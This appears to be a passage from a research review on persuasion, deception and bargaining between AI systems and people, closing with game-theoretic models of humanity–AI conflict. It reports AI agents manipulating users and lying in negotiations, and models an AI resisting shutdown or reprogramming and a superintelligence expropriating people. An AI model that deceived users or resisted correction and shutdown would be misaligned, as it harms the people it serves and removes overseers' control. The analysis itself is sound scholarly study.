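The prosecutor has to commit to reporting the result even when it clears the defendant. Without this commitment, the prosecutor would claim guilt every time, and the judge would ignore the claim. Like publishing a rule for random checks, the commitment helps whoever makes it because it binds them to a probability. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that it is realistic to assume such commitment where the law requires disclosure, where researchers must register a drug trial before it starts, or where customers can try the software for themselves.

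They also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than this one. So 60% is the limit for any prosecutor who faces this judge. An AI that understood her perfectly could reach but not exceed it.

### What protects the judge

The judge's own protection is more general than the example. Let *P*(*s*) be the probability of message *s*, and let *E*[*u*(*a*) | *s*] be the receiver's expected payoff from action *a* after seeing it. Then

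Σ *P*(*s*) max over *a* of *E*[*u*(*a*) | *s*] ≥ max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*)*E*[*u*(*a*) | *s*].

The left side is the receiver's average payoff when she responds as well as possible to each message, and the right side is the best average payoff she can get with no message. The left side can't be smaller, because she could always ignore the message. A sender can therefore gain a great deal from a receiver who responds this way, but can't make her worse off on average than she would be with no message.

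The guarantee covers only the person who decides, not the 30 innocent people whom the judge convicts. It also holds only relative to having no evidence, so someone who relies on an AI's report instead of an independent one that would have revealed the truth can lose a lot.

It has three conditions: the receiver knows how the sender produced the evidence, she applies Bayes' rule correctly, and her preferences stay fixed. Even the first is hard to meet outside a courtroom with two possible verdicts. One participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong forum discussion about applying the model to persuasive AI, expects that defining all possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

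### When the judge is wrong about the evidence

If the judge believes every report of guilt, the prosecutor can report guilt every time. The judge then convicts everyone and is right only 30% of the time.

A more suspicious judge can do just as badly. If she believes that at most 3/7 of innocent defendants are reported guilty, she will convict on a report of guilt, so a prosecutor who secretly reports guilt every time gets everyone convicted. Knowing that the sender is biased doesn't protect her unless she also knows roughly how biased the evidence is.

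Being able to cheat can still hurt the prosecutor if the judge knows about it. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the sender's commitment holds only with some probability, and otherwise the sender chooses the message. Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor can replace the investigation's result in some share of cases. If that share is at most 3/7, the prosecutor can still get 60% convictions by making the other investigations more accurate. Above 3/7, a report of guilt can never raise the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt to 50%, so she acquits everyone. An AI's owner may therefore gain by letting outsiders make the AI's reports harder to falsify.

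The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes. If she starts out thinking that 25% of defendants are guilty, the investigation described above raises her estimate to just 44%, and she never convicts. A prosecutor who isn't sure whether her starting belief is 25% or 30% can reduce the share of innocent defendants the investigation points to from 3/7 to 1/3. A judge with either starting belief would then convict whenever the investigation points to guilt, but that happens in only 53% of cases. Kosterina (2022), in *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, finds that a sender who doesn't know the receiver's starting belief has to hedge in a similar way.

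Past decisions may give only a rough idea of that belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) describes a hypothetical prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. By the averaging rule, that rate is consistent with any share of guilty defendants from 20% to 70%. An AI that could estimate the judge's belief more precisely would get more convictions, and the judge would be right less often, even though she is perfectly rational.

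### When the judge reasons badly

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies receivers who know how the sender produced the evidence but don't apply Bayes' rule correctly. For many common mistakes, the receiver's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct belief. The theorist can then still find the sender's best strategy by drawing the lowest concave curve above the sender's payoffs, after adjusting those payoffs for the distortion.

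Two such mistakes have opposite effects on the judge. A *conservative* judge moves only part of the way from her old belief to the correct new one. If she moves halfway, the prosecutor needs evidence that would make a Bayesian 70% sure of guilt. A judge with *base-rate neglect* gives too little weight to how common guilt is. If she uses the square root of the correct starting odds of 3 to 7, the prosecutor can use an investigation that points to guilt for about 65% of innocent defendants. The table gives the results when the prosecutor chooses the most effective investigation for each judge.

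| Judge | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sees no evidence | 0% | 70% |
| Applies Bayes' rule | 60% | 70% |
| Moves halfway to the correct belief | 43% | 87% |
| Uses the square root of the starting odds | 76% | 54% |
| Takes reports at face value | 100% | 30% |

The conservative judge does better than the Bayesian judge because the prosecutor has to give the conservative judge better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang likewise find that a customer biased against a product can end up better off than an unbiased one. The judge with base-rate neglect knew exactly how the prosecutor had produced the evidence, but she would have done better without it.

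Conservative people, who update their beliefs too little, are not always harder to exploit. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two distortions of this kind can be ranked by how easy they make persuasion across all possible payoffs, as long as different correct beliefs lead to different distorted ones. But at the extremes, a receiver who never changes her mind is the worst for the sender, and one who adopts any belief the sender suggests is the best.

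Their model also allows only one piece of evidence, but a conversation with an AI can last for hours. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that presenting evidence in stages never helps the persuader against a Bayesian, but often helps against a conservative receiver. When a report clears a defendant, a Bayesian judge is certain of innocence, and no later evidence can change her mind. The conservative judge in the table still sees a 15% chance of guilt, so a second investigation can lead her to convict about 3% of the people the first one proved innocent. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also stresses that revealing information gradually matters more when receivers don't follow Bayes' rule.

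An AI might both supply the evidence and explain it. *Strategic Interpretations*, by Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen, studies a sender who can influence how the receiver understands messages. De Clippel and Zhang report that this influence sometimes lets the sender persuade the receiver completely. A user who asks an AI what the AI's own test results mean is in a position similar to the receiver's.

### Exaggeration

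People don't treat cheap talk as equilibrium predicts. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) describes an experiment by Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver wanted to choose the same number, while the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number 0, 1 or 2 higher.

When the difference was 0, senders told the truth and receivers believed them. When it was 2, in equilibrium messages would carry no information and receivers would always choose 3. But the actual messages still contained some truth, and receivers followed them more closely than was in their interest. When senders lied, they exaggerated in the direction that would benefit them if the receiver believed them.

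Crawford explains this with level-k reasoning. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes the message. A level-1 sender exaggerates by the difference between the two players' ideals, and a level-1 receiver subtracts that amount. A level-2 sender exaggerates by twice as much, and so on. Because players at every level start from the literal meaning, their messages still convey some of the truth.

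Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani published a related model in 2007, in which some receivers believe whatever they hear and the rest are fully rational. In the house repairs example, if costs have no upper limit and half of all customers are credulous, the AI adds 20 to the correct figure for everyone because it can't tell the two groups apart. Credulous customers then spend 10 more than the AI would like, while rational ones subtract the 20 and spend 10 less. These two errors balance, so the AI has no reason to change the figure.

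Wary customers therefore learn the exact truth, which they couldn't do when everyone was wary. If the share of credulous customers is *n*, the AI exaggerates by 10/*n*, so it adds 50 when one customer in five is credulous. Credulous customers are worse off when fewer of the other customers are credulous.

An AI that could recognise credulous customers would add only 10 when talking to them, because that produces exactly its preferred outcome. This would reduce the harm to them. But its messages to wary customers would become vague again, so those customers would lose useful information.

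### Lies between enemies

Deception often works in war, even though in theory messages should be useless when interests are directly opposed. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would attack Calais. The Germans defended Calais too heavily, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford asks why the Germans believed a message from an enemy, and why the Allies didn't feint at Normandy and land at Calais, since a victory at Calais would have been worth more.

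His model, first published in 2003, mixes level-k players with sophisticated ones who know how common each kind is. If sophisticated players are common, the outcome is the same as if nobody could send messages. If they are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of receiver. Even a sophisticated receiver can fall for it, because the best response to senders in general may be wrong for a rare sophisticated one. In this equilibrium, the sender wins the lesser prize, as the Allies did.

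A true message can mislead people. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, General Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff and takes that road into the ambush. An AI that knew a person always expected it to lie could mislead them by telling the truth.

In this model, unlike in the house repairs example, unsophisticated people are safer when there are few of them, because the sender has to consider how everyone else will respond. That protection would disappear if an AI could tell which kind of person it was dealing with.

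### How honesty on small matters buys belief on a large one

An AI's good record is evidence that it can be trusted, but the AI may have built that record to exploit people's trust. *Towards a theory of deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) defines deception as choosing actions that lead others to false conclusions in order to profit from those conclusions. As in Jehiel's analogy-based equilibrium, receivers know only how opponents behave on average across many situations, but here they know a separate average for each type of opponent.

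Take the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. Suppose half of all people are manipulative, and that manipulative people look others in the eye only when they have something to gain, which is one conversation in ten. Honest people always do so. Someone who knows only these overall frequencies will think that a person who makes eye contact is honest with probability

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91.

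But when something is at stake, everyone makes eye contact, so the true probability is still 0.5. An AI could similarly exploit any cue that people take as a sign of honesty.

Ettinger and Jehiel also show that deception can overcome the protection that people normally have in zero-sum games. In this adaptation of their example, an AI and a person play the following game twice. Each number is the amount the AI wins and the person loses.

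| | Person chooses left | Person chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| AI chooses top | 5 | 3 |
| AI chooses middle | 0 | 7 |
| AI chooses bottom | 5.5 | 0 |

The person can keep their average loss over both rounds to 70/9, or about 7.8, by choosing left with probability 4/9 in each round. But suppose half of all AIs are a simple type that always plays top, and the other half are a calculating type that plays top in the first round and middle in the second. The person has learned that the simple type always plays top and that the calculating type plays top half the time, but not that the calculating type's choice depends on the round.

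The person chooses left in the first round, and the AI plays top and wins 5. The person now thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the AI is the simple type, and so a 5/6 chance that it will play top again. Right is the best response to that belief. A calculating AI then plays middle and wins 7, for a total of 12. The simple type wins 8, so the person loses 10 on average. They had a safe strategy but gave it up because they thought they could do better. (In Crawford's model, according to Ettinger and Jehiel, players who draw inferences are fully rational and never get less than the value of the game.)

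### The experiment

Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested this kind of deception with 417 participants, mostly students in Paris. In each of 20 rounds, the sender learned whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1 and earned more the closer it was to the hidden number. After choosing, the receiver learned whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as any other. In the main version, one sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's choice was from the hidden number. Receivers knew the share of machines and that human senders lied half the time on average.

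An obvious strategy for a deceptive sender is to tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. If everyone used their information perfectly, only about 14% of human senders would do this in equilibrium, and they would do no better than by lying sooner. If more senders did it, receivers would become suspicious in the fifth round, and the senders would gain nothing from their earlier honesty.

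In the experiment, 28% of human senders used the trick. They averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. Among receivers who had seen no lie in the first four rounds, 57% never became more cautious, even in the fifth. Another 24% grew increasingly trusting but held back in the fifth round. Those who never became more cautious averaged 615 points over the five rounds, while those who held back in the fifth averaged 695.

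The trusting receivers' mistake was understandable. If human senders lied at random half the time, four true messages in a row would mean an 80% chance that the sender was a machine. In fact, receivers were more likely to meet a human using the trick than a machine.

Ettinger and Jehiel fit these results well with a model in which three quarters of players reason coarsely. They chose that share after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence. But the proportion of senders who used the trick also stayed roughly the same when the fifth round counted for more or there were fewer machines, as their model predicts, whereas the standard equilibrium predicts a change.

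In the main version of the game, receivers didn't know that human senders wanted to mislead them. In another version receivers did know, but the first two times they played, both sides behaved much as they did in the main version. Some learning appeared only later. So knowing the sender's motive helped receivers little without experience of how the sender would act on it.

### What does scepticism cost?

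A receiver who ignored every message and always chose one half would have earned a guaranteed 675 points over the five rounds, 60 more than the trusting receivers averaged but 20 less than the cautious ones did. Outside the fifth round, however, receivers who had seen no lies trusted the sender less than would have been best, given how senders behaved.

How much a sceptic loses depends on how many senders are honest. Suppose the judge hears from an AI instead of a prosecutor. Some AIs always report the truth, the rest always report guilt, and she can't tell which kind she has. If 80% are honest, following the reports makes her right 86% of the time, compared with 70% if she ignores them. If only half are honest, following the reports makes her right 65% of the time, so she should ignore them. She then gets no benefit from the honest AIs, even though their reports are always correct. Following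 the reports is better than ignoring them only if more than 4/7 of the AIs, or about 57%, are honest.

Even if dishonest AIs never fool anyone, they therefore make honest AIs and their users worse off. An honest AI's developer has a reason to pay for outside verification, since the judge can't rely on the AI's own claim to be honest.

A person who can't verify an AI's honesty can copy the cautious receivers, who trusted the sender on small matters and held back on the large one. But everyone in the experiment knew the fifth round was the important one. In real life, the AI may know better than the person which question matters most. The person also has little evidence about how the AI behaves when the stakes are high, because such occasions are rare.

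## What happens when machines actually play, persuade or negotiate with people?

When an AI does well against people in an experiment, the result can support the claim that the machine earned more, that the people ended up worse off than they would have been without it, or that it manipulated them by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Earning more doesn't imply harm, since a shrewd buyer can take most of the gain from a deal that still benefits the seller. Nor does a loss imply manipulation, because someone can knowingly lose money to a better player. The experiments below mostly support the claim that the machine earned more.

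### Training a machine to steer people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, ran the earliest experiment that closely matches the theory of planners and learners. They trained a small neural network on records of people playing a game until it could predict a person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person, because training it on real people would have taken far too long. When the adversary faced a real person, the first network kept track of that person's history, which the adversary used to plan.

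In the first game, a person chose between two squares 100 times and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It tried to make the person prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants still chose the target 70% of the time.

In simulations, the adversary did this mostly through timing. It first rewarded the target repeatedly until the player settled on it. From then on, it assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the player was unlikely to choose that square and discover them, while rewarding the target only occasionally, and more often if the player strayed. People saw only the result of the square they chose. The mean-based learners described earlier would also know what the other square would have earned, so the adversary could not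 hide rewards from them this way.

The adversary also needed the right model of its opponent. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. This adversary steered Q-learning to the target 73% of the time, but steered the model that imitated people there only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data succeeded against Q-learning only 55% of the time. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, the 2019 paper by Dan and Loewenstein that introduced this task, found a similar pattern in simulations. A reward schedule based on the correct model of the learner produced 64% target choices, compared with 55% for one designed by intuition and 53% for one based on the wrong model.

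The adversary clearly influenced people, and it arguably manipulated them, since it used real rewards to give a false impression of the two squares. It is much less clear that it left them worse off. Always choosing the target would have earned 25 rewards, and so would always choosing the other square. Flipping a coin would also have earned 25 on average, and the adversary could not have steered those choices.

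The second game gives better evidence of harm. People saw 350 signals and had to press a key for the common kind but not for the rare kind, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary controlled only the order of the signals and received no information about the person playing. The 139 people who faced the adversary made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. A machine can therefore make people perform worse using only general patterns in how people behave.

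### Using the same skill to exploit people or treat them fairly

In the third game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the machine. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the machine returned a share of the tripled amount. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the machine to earn as much as possible and another to make its total earnings and the person's as equal as possible.

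The selfish version, which played 209 people, began with high repayments to win their trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that chose its repayments at random. Its strategy resembles the trick of telling the truth until the fifth round in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment, but the machine learned it through practice.

The fair version, which played 155 people, also began with generous repayments, to encourage people to invest enough for an equal split to be possible. If someone invests 10 units, a repayment of 10 leaves each side with 20. If they invest less than 5, they keep more than 15 and the machine receives less than 15, so no repayment can equalize the two sides. The final gap in earnings was smaller than with either the selfish version or the random partner. A machine that can predict how people will respond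 can therefore use that ability to benefit them or to exploit them, depending on its goal.

The selfish version earned more, and it used early generosity to exploit trust. The statistical tests compare the machines' earnings and the gap between the two sides, so they don't show whether the selfish version left people worse off. That would require comparing people's earnings with a baseline such as the 200 units they could have kept by never investing.

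### Who is easiest to steer?

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues studied the two-choice and key-pressing tasks with a much smaller network that is easier to interpret. They looked for the preferences that a person's choices drift towards if the same outcome keeps recurring. They found that an adversary changes these preferences instead of winning each choice separately. The people who resisted, about 36%, had almost no initial preference between the options. A person's initial preferences predicted how susceptible they were, with a correlation of −0.60.

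George and colleagues suggest fitting a small network to the records of an online service's users and flagging any users whose tendencies drift outside the normal range. This might reveal that the service is steering people, but an investigator would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as an improvement in one of the options.

Letting an AI make the choices isn't necessarily safer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against each of four language models in the same two-choice task in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025). The share of target choices rose from 30% to 68% for GPT-3.5, from 57% to 93% for GPT-4, from 38% to 94% for Gemini 1.5 and from 62% to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. The last three were more rigid than people and tended to stick with an option once it had given a reward. All four models are old, so current ones may be harder to steer.

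A machine that works alongside people can use the same approach. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an adversarial machine on a team with humans predicts how much influence the team will give each member. A planning algorithm uses this prediction to decide when the machine should give the team a false answer and when a true one.

### How well can machines predict people in unfamiliar games?

Dezfouli and colleagues needed records of people playing the same game. But in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a machine could predict play in games that were not in its training data. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,900 people in 2,416 computer-generated two-player, two-action games.

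A neural network trained on these choices predicted them better than the leading theories did. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues scored the other models on a scale from 0% (random guessing) to 100% (matching the neural network).

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with unreliable choices and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with reliability varying by game | 96% |
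| Depth of reasoning and reliability both varying by game | 97% |

The improvement from 82% to 96% came mainly from letting a person's reliability, λ in quantal response, depend on the game. Reliability was lower in harder games, which required more steps of reasoning, involved more difficult trade-offs or had more unequal payoffs. People also took longer over these games and, in a follow-up with 500 new games, felt less sure that they had chosen well. This suggests that an AI that controls how a choice is set up could cause people to make mistakes by complicating it, although the experiment did not test this.

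The 97% score means that the model is almost as accurate as the neural network, not that it is almost perfect. Both predict what share of people will choose each action rather than what a particular person will do. If a model knows that 60% of people choose a certain action, its best guess about a stranger is still wrong 40% of the time. Participants got no feedback between games, so the results cover first reactions and don't show how people adapt to an opponent.

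Finally, every game had at least one equilibrium in fixed actions, so the study excluded matching pennies and the checking game, where players have the most reason to be unpredictable. The study therefore shows that machines predict crowds very well in a broad set of simple games, which is enough to choose a good price or offer for a whole population, but not that they can foresee an individual's moves in a contest. No machine played against the participants, so none of the three claims applies here.

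### Persuading people

Prediction may matter less in conversation than the theory suggests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared leading AI systems with expert human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had text conversations with a human or an AI, without being told which. In the first three, the conversations were about British policy, and participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and afterwards.

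The persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to do research in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. The table shows how many points each group moved people's opinions, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved those opinions.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
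|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at points in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect increased only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

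The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how much opinions moved, and more closely than the number of accurate claims did.

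An AI can therefore be the better persuader, at least in text, without being better at predicting people, so being hard to read may offer little protection. However, the experiment didn't measure how well either side predicted responses, so prediction may have contributed to the result.

In the last experiment, participants spoke to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

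Donors had less money afterwards but weren't necessarily worse off, since they may have been glad to give. In the political experiments, whether people ended up better informed depended on the accuracy of what they heard. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. People were bad at telling the difference, as their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

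That weakness would make manipulation easy, but the study does not show that the AI's advantage came from manipulation. In the political experiments, the AI was instructed to persuade by providing information. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

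*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) tested manipulation directly in a smaller experiment. It randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI agents for help with financial and emotional decisions. One agent tried to serve the user's interests, another had a hidden goal, and the third had a hidden goal and instructions to use established psychological tactics. Both agents with hidden goals significantly shifted people's choices, and the tactics added little to the effect. This is stronger evidence of manipulation because the experiment was designed to test covert influence. But it compared the manipulative agents with a helpful AI, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with no AI.

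### Bargaining against a language model

Negotiation gives a clearer measure of how much each side gains. The joint gain from a deal is what the two sides get beyond what they would get by walking away. If a seller would accept anything above $100 and a buyer would pay up to $200, a price of $140 gives the buyer 60% of the joint gain and the seller 40%.

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students who had taken a negotiation course bargained with GPT-5. In one exercise, they haggled over the price of a property, and GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the joint gain in the 68 negotiations used for the main analysis. In the other, they negotiated several terms of a job offer, and the students had just received extra training in this kind of bargaining. GPT-5 took an average of 46.2% in 40 negotiations, which was not significantly different from an even split.

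GPT-5 earned more than the students in the property exercise, but it was not necessarily the better negotiator. It was always the buyer and the students were always the sellers, so if the exercise favours buyers, a human buyer might also have taken more than half. The job exercise avoids this problem because the researchers randomized the roles and balanced them in the analysis.

A person can also get a smaller share without being worse off. In a similar job negotiation, pairs of students achieved an average of 87% of the largest possible joint gain, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%. If an AI and a person also reached 96%, the person would need only 45.5% of that gain to do as well as in an even split with another student. A share between 45.5% and half would leave the person better off, even though the AI would earn more. This is only an illustration, because no student in that exercise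 bargained with an AI.

The evidence on deception comes from negotiations between models. AI judges, whose ratings the researchers checked against human ones, found that lie rates varied widely, with Grok 4 at about 11%, for example, and Gemini 3 Pro at about 40%. Models that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the joint gain. Lying was often more common when models haggled over a single price, where claims about costs or other offers are hard to check. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% when only the price was at stake. It is still unclear whether lies would work as well against people, and whether GPT-5 used them to get its 60%.

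*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) measured how much whole groups gained from trading. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o agents did about equally well, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Programs that used Bayesian reasoning did best, capturing 74–80% of the possible gains. These figures don't show which side wins when a person bargains with a machine.

### When AI agents bargain for both sides

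If people also use AI agents, the difference between the agents may matter more than the difference between people and machines. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and an AI agent with a $100 budget then traded for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the market whose trades the employees carried out.

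Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of being Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

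People barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. They rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and those made by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Instructing an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

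This pilot study had clear limits. AI agents bargained on both sides, and Anthropic, which developed both models, ran the study with volunteers from its own staff. Anthropic also notes that it did not assign the completed deals at random, so the estimated price differences may be too large if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

The study supports the claim that a stronger agent earns more for its user. People with Haiku got worse prices than they would have with Opus, but the study included no market where people bargained for themselves, so we don't know whether they would have done better without an agent. People can fail to notice a worse price without having been manipulated, but failing to notice makes the problem harder to correct, because people who think a deal is fair have no reason to complain or look for a better agent.

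Other experiments suggest that more capable models do not always get better terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chain bargaining, found that they tended towards balanced deals, so a company that used one as its buyer would not necessarily pay less. When the retail price of the goods doubled, the smaller models took a larger share as buyers, while the most capable model's share stayed fairly stable.

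*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) also found that a model's results depended on whether it was buying or selling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best of six models as a seller but did poorly as a buyer. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to outearn its opponents in both roles. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version had very similar scores on general tests, yet the smaller one did much worse at bargaining. Someone choosing an AI agent therefore can't rely on general test scores to predict which will get the better price.

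## What do models of conflict between humanity and a superior AI show?

The experiments so far have involved small sums of money and short conversations. Nobody can run an experiment on a struggle for control between humanity and an AI more capable than any person, so researchers have modeled that struggle instead. Most of the models are small games whose outcomes depend heavily on the payoffs and moves the theorist chose. Changing one assumption at a time is a good way to find out which conclusions are robust.

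### Running an AI or shutting it down

*Games between humans and AIs* (DeCanio, 2018) uses two-by-two games in which the players only rank the four outcomes. Brams looked for his paradox in the same kind of game. Suppose humanity can run an AI or shut it down, and the AI can be benign or hostile. The table shows one possible pair of rankings, with humanity's listed first and 4 marking the best outcome.

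| | AI is benign | AI is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity runs the AI | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Humanity shuts it down | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The AI prefers to be hostile whatever humanity does, so humanity shuts it down, although both would prefer a benign AI that is left running. DeCanio notes that in some of these games a guarantee of benign behaviour would make both sides better off. In this game it would raise the AI's outcome from 2 to 3, so the AI would gain from being able to commit to benign behaviour.

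If the AI's two favourite outcomes are swapped, so that it would rather run and be benign than run and be hostile, running a benign AI becomes an equilibrium, and it is the best outcome for both sides. Shutting down a hostile AI also remains an equilibrium. If humanity is so averse to risk that it prefers a shutdown whatever the AI does, it shuts the AI down under either ranking. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the AI's preferences, which DeCanio says nobody can know in advance if the AI is superintelligent.

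### Mutual attack and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes conflict the default. They treat humanity as one player and AIs as another. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, meaning try to permanently disempower or destroy it. These illustrative payoffs have the structure they describe.

| | AIs leave humanity alone | AIs attack |
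|---|---|---|
| Humanity leaves AIs alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humanity attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and an AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium. They base the payoffs on the fact that an AI is legally its developer's property. A company gains by switching off or reprogramming an AI whose goals only partly match the company's. Either action would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to shut it down.

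Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would help. People couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs became more capable, and the AI's gain from it would roughly equal humanity's loss. In the table, each side would need a payoff of at least 5 from peace to have no reason to attack, but peace is worth only 6 in total, so no way of dividing it would satisfy both.

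Their solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Courts could not enforce a promise between the two sides not to destroy each other, because the victim could no longer sue, but they could enforce many small trades, and the gains would add up. Suppose trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side. Peace is then an equilibrium, because attacking a peaceful partner yields only 5.

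Trading rights can make peace possible, but both sides may still start a war out of fear. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium because a side that stays peaceful while the other attacks gets 0. With these payoffs, each side prefers peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to choose it. If peace were worth 14 to each side, 10% would be enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to be astronomical, in which case peace would require little trust. They also argue that the law can act as a focal point by giving each side a reason to expect peace from the other.

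The argument covers only AIs of "moderate power", for which an all-out conflict with humanity would be risky. Suppose an AI is certain to win and gets a payoff of 5 from attacking, whatever humanity does. It chooses peace only if trading with people is worth more than everything it could seize from them. Salib and Goldstein point out that people may keep a *comparative advantage* even if the AI is better at every task, because the AI's time may have more valuable uses. However, this shows only that the AI would gain more from trading with people than from ignoring them, and it might gain still more by taking their land and energy.

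### Would a superintelligence leave people anything?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers an AI that is too strong for people to resist and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants zinc that people own, perhaps to make paperclips. Thompson first assumes that people can still punish the AI, then weakens their position in three steps.

- **People can punish theft.** The AI prefers theft to trade, but prefers trade to theft followed by punishment. It trades if punishing a theft would cost people less than putting up with it.
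- **People can only leave.** If the AI takes everything, people move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI. A patient AI takes less so that they will stay.
- **People can't leave.** They produce less after the AI takes everything. A patient AI therefore taxes them lightly enough that they keep working.
- **The AI has only one chance to take anything.** People produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to produce more.

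The same condition governs the second and third cases. Let *S* be what the AI gets by taking everything now, *s* what it then gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets in every period if it shows restraint. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a payoff one period away relative to the same payoff now. The AI shows restraint if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

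If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, δ must be at least 1/2. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

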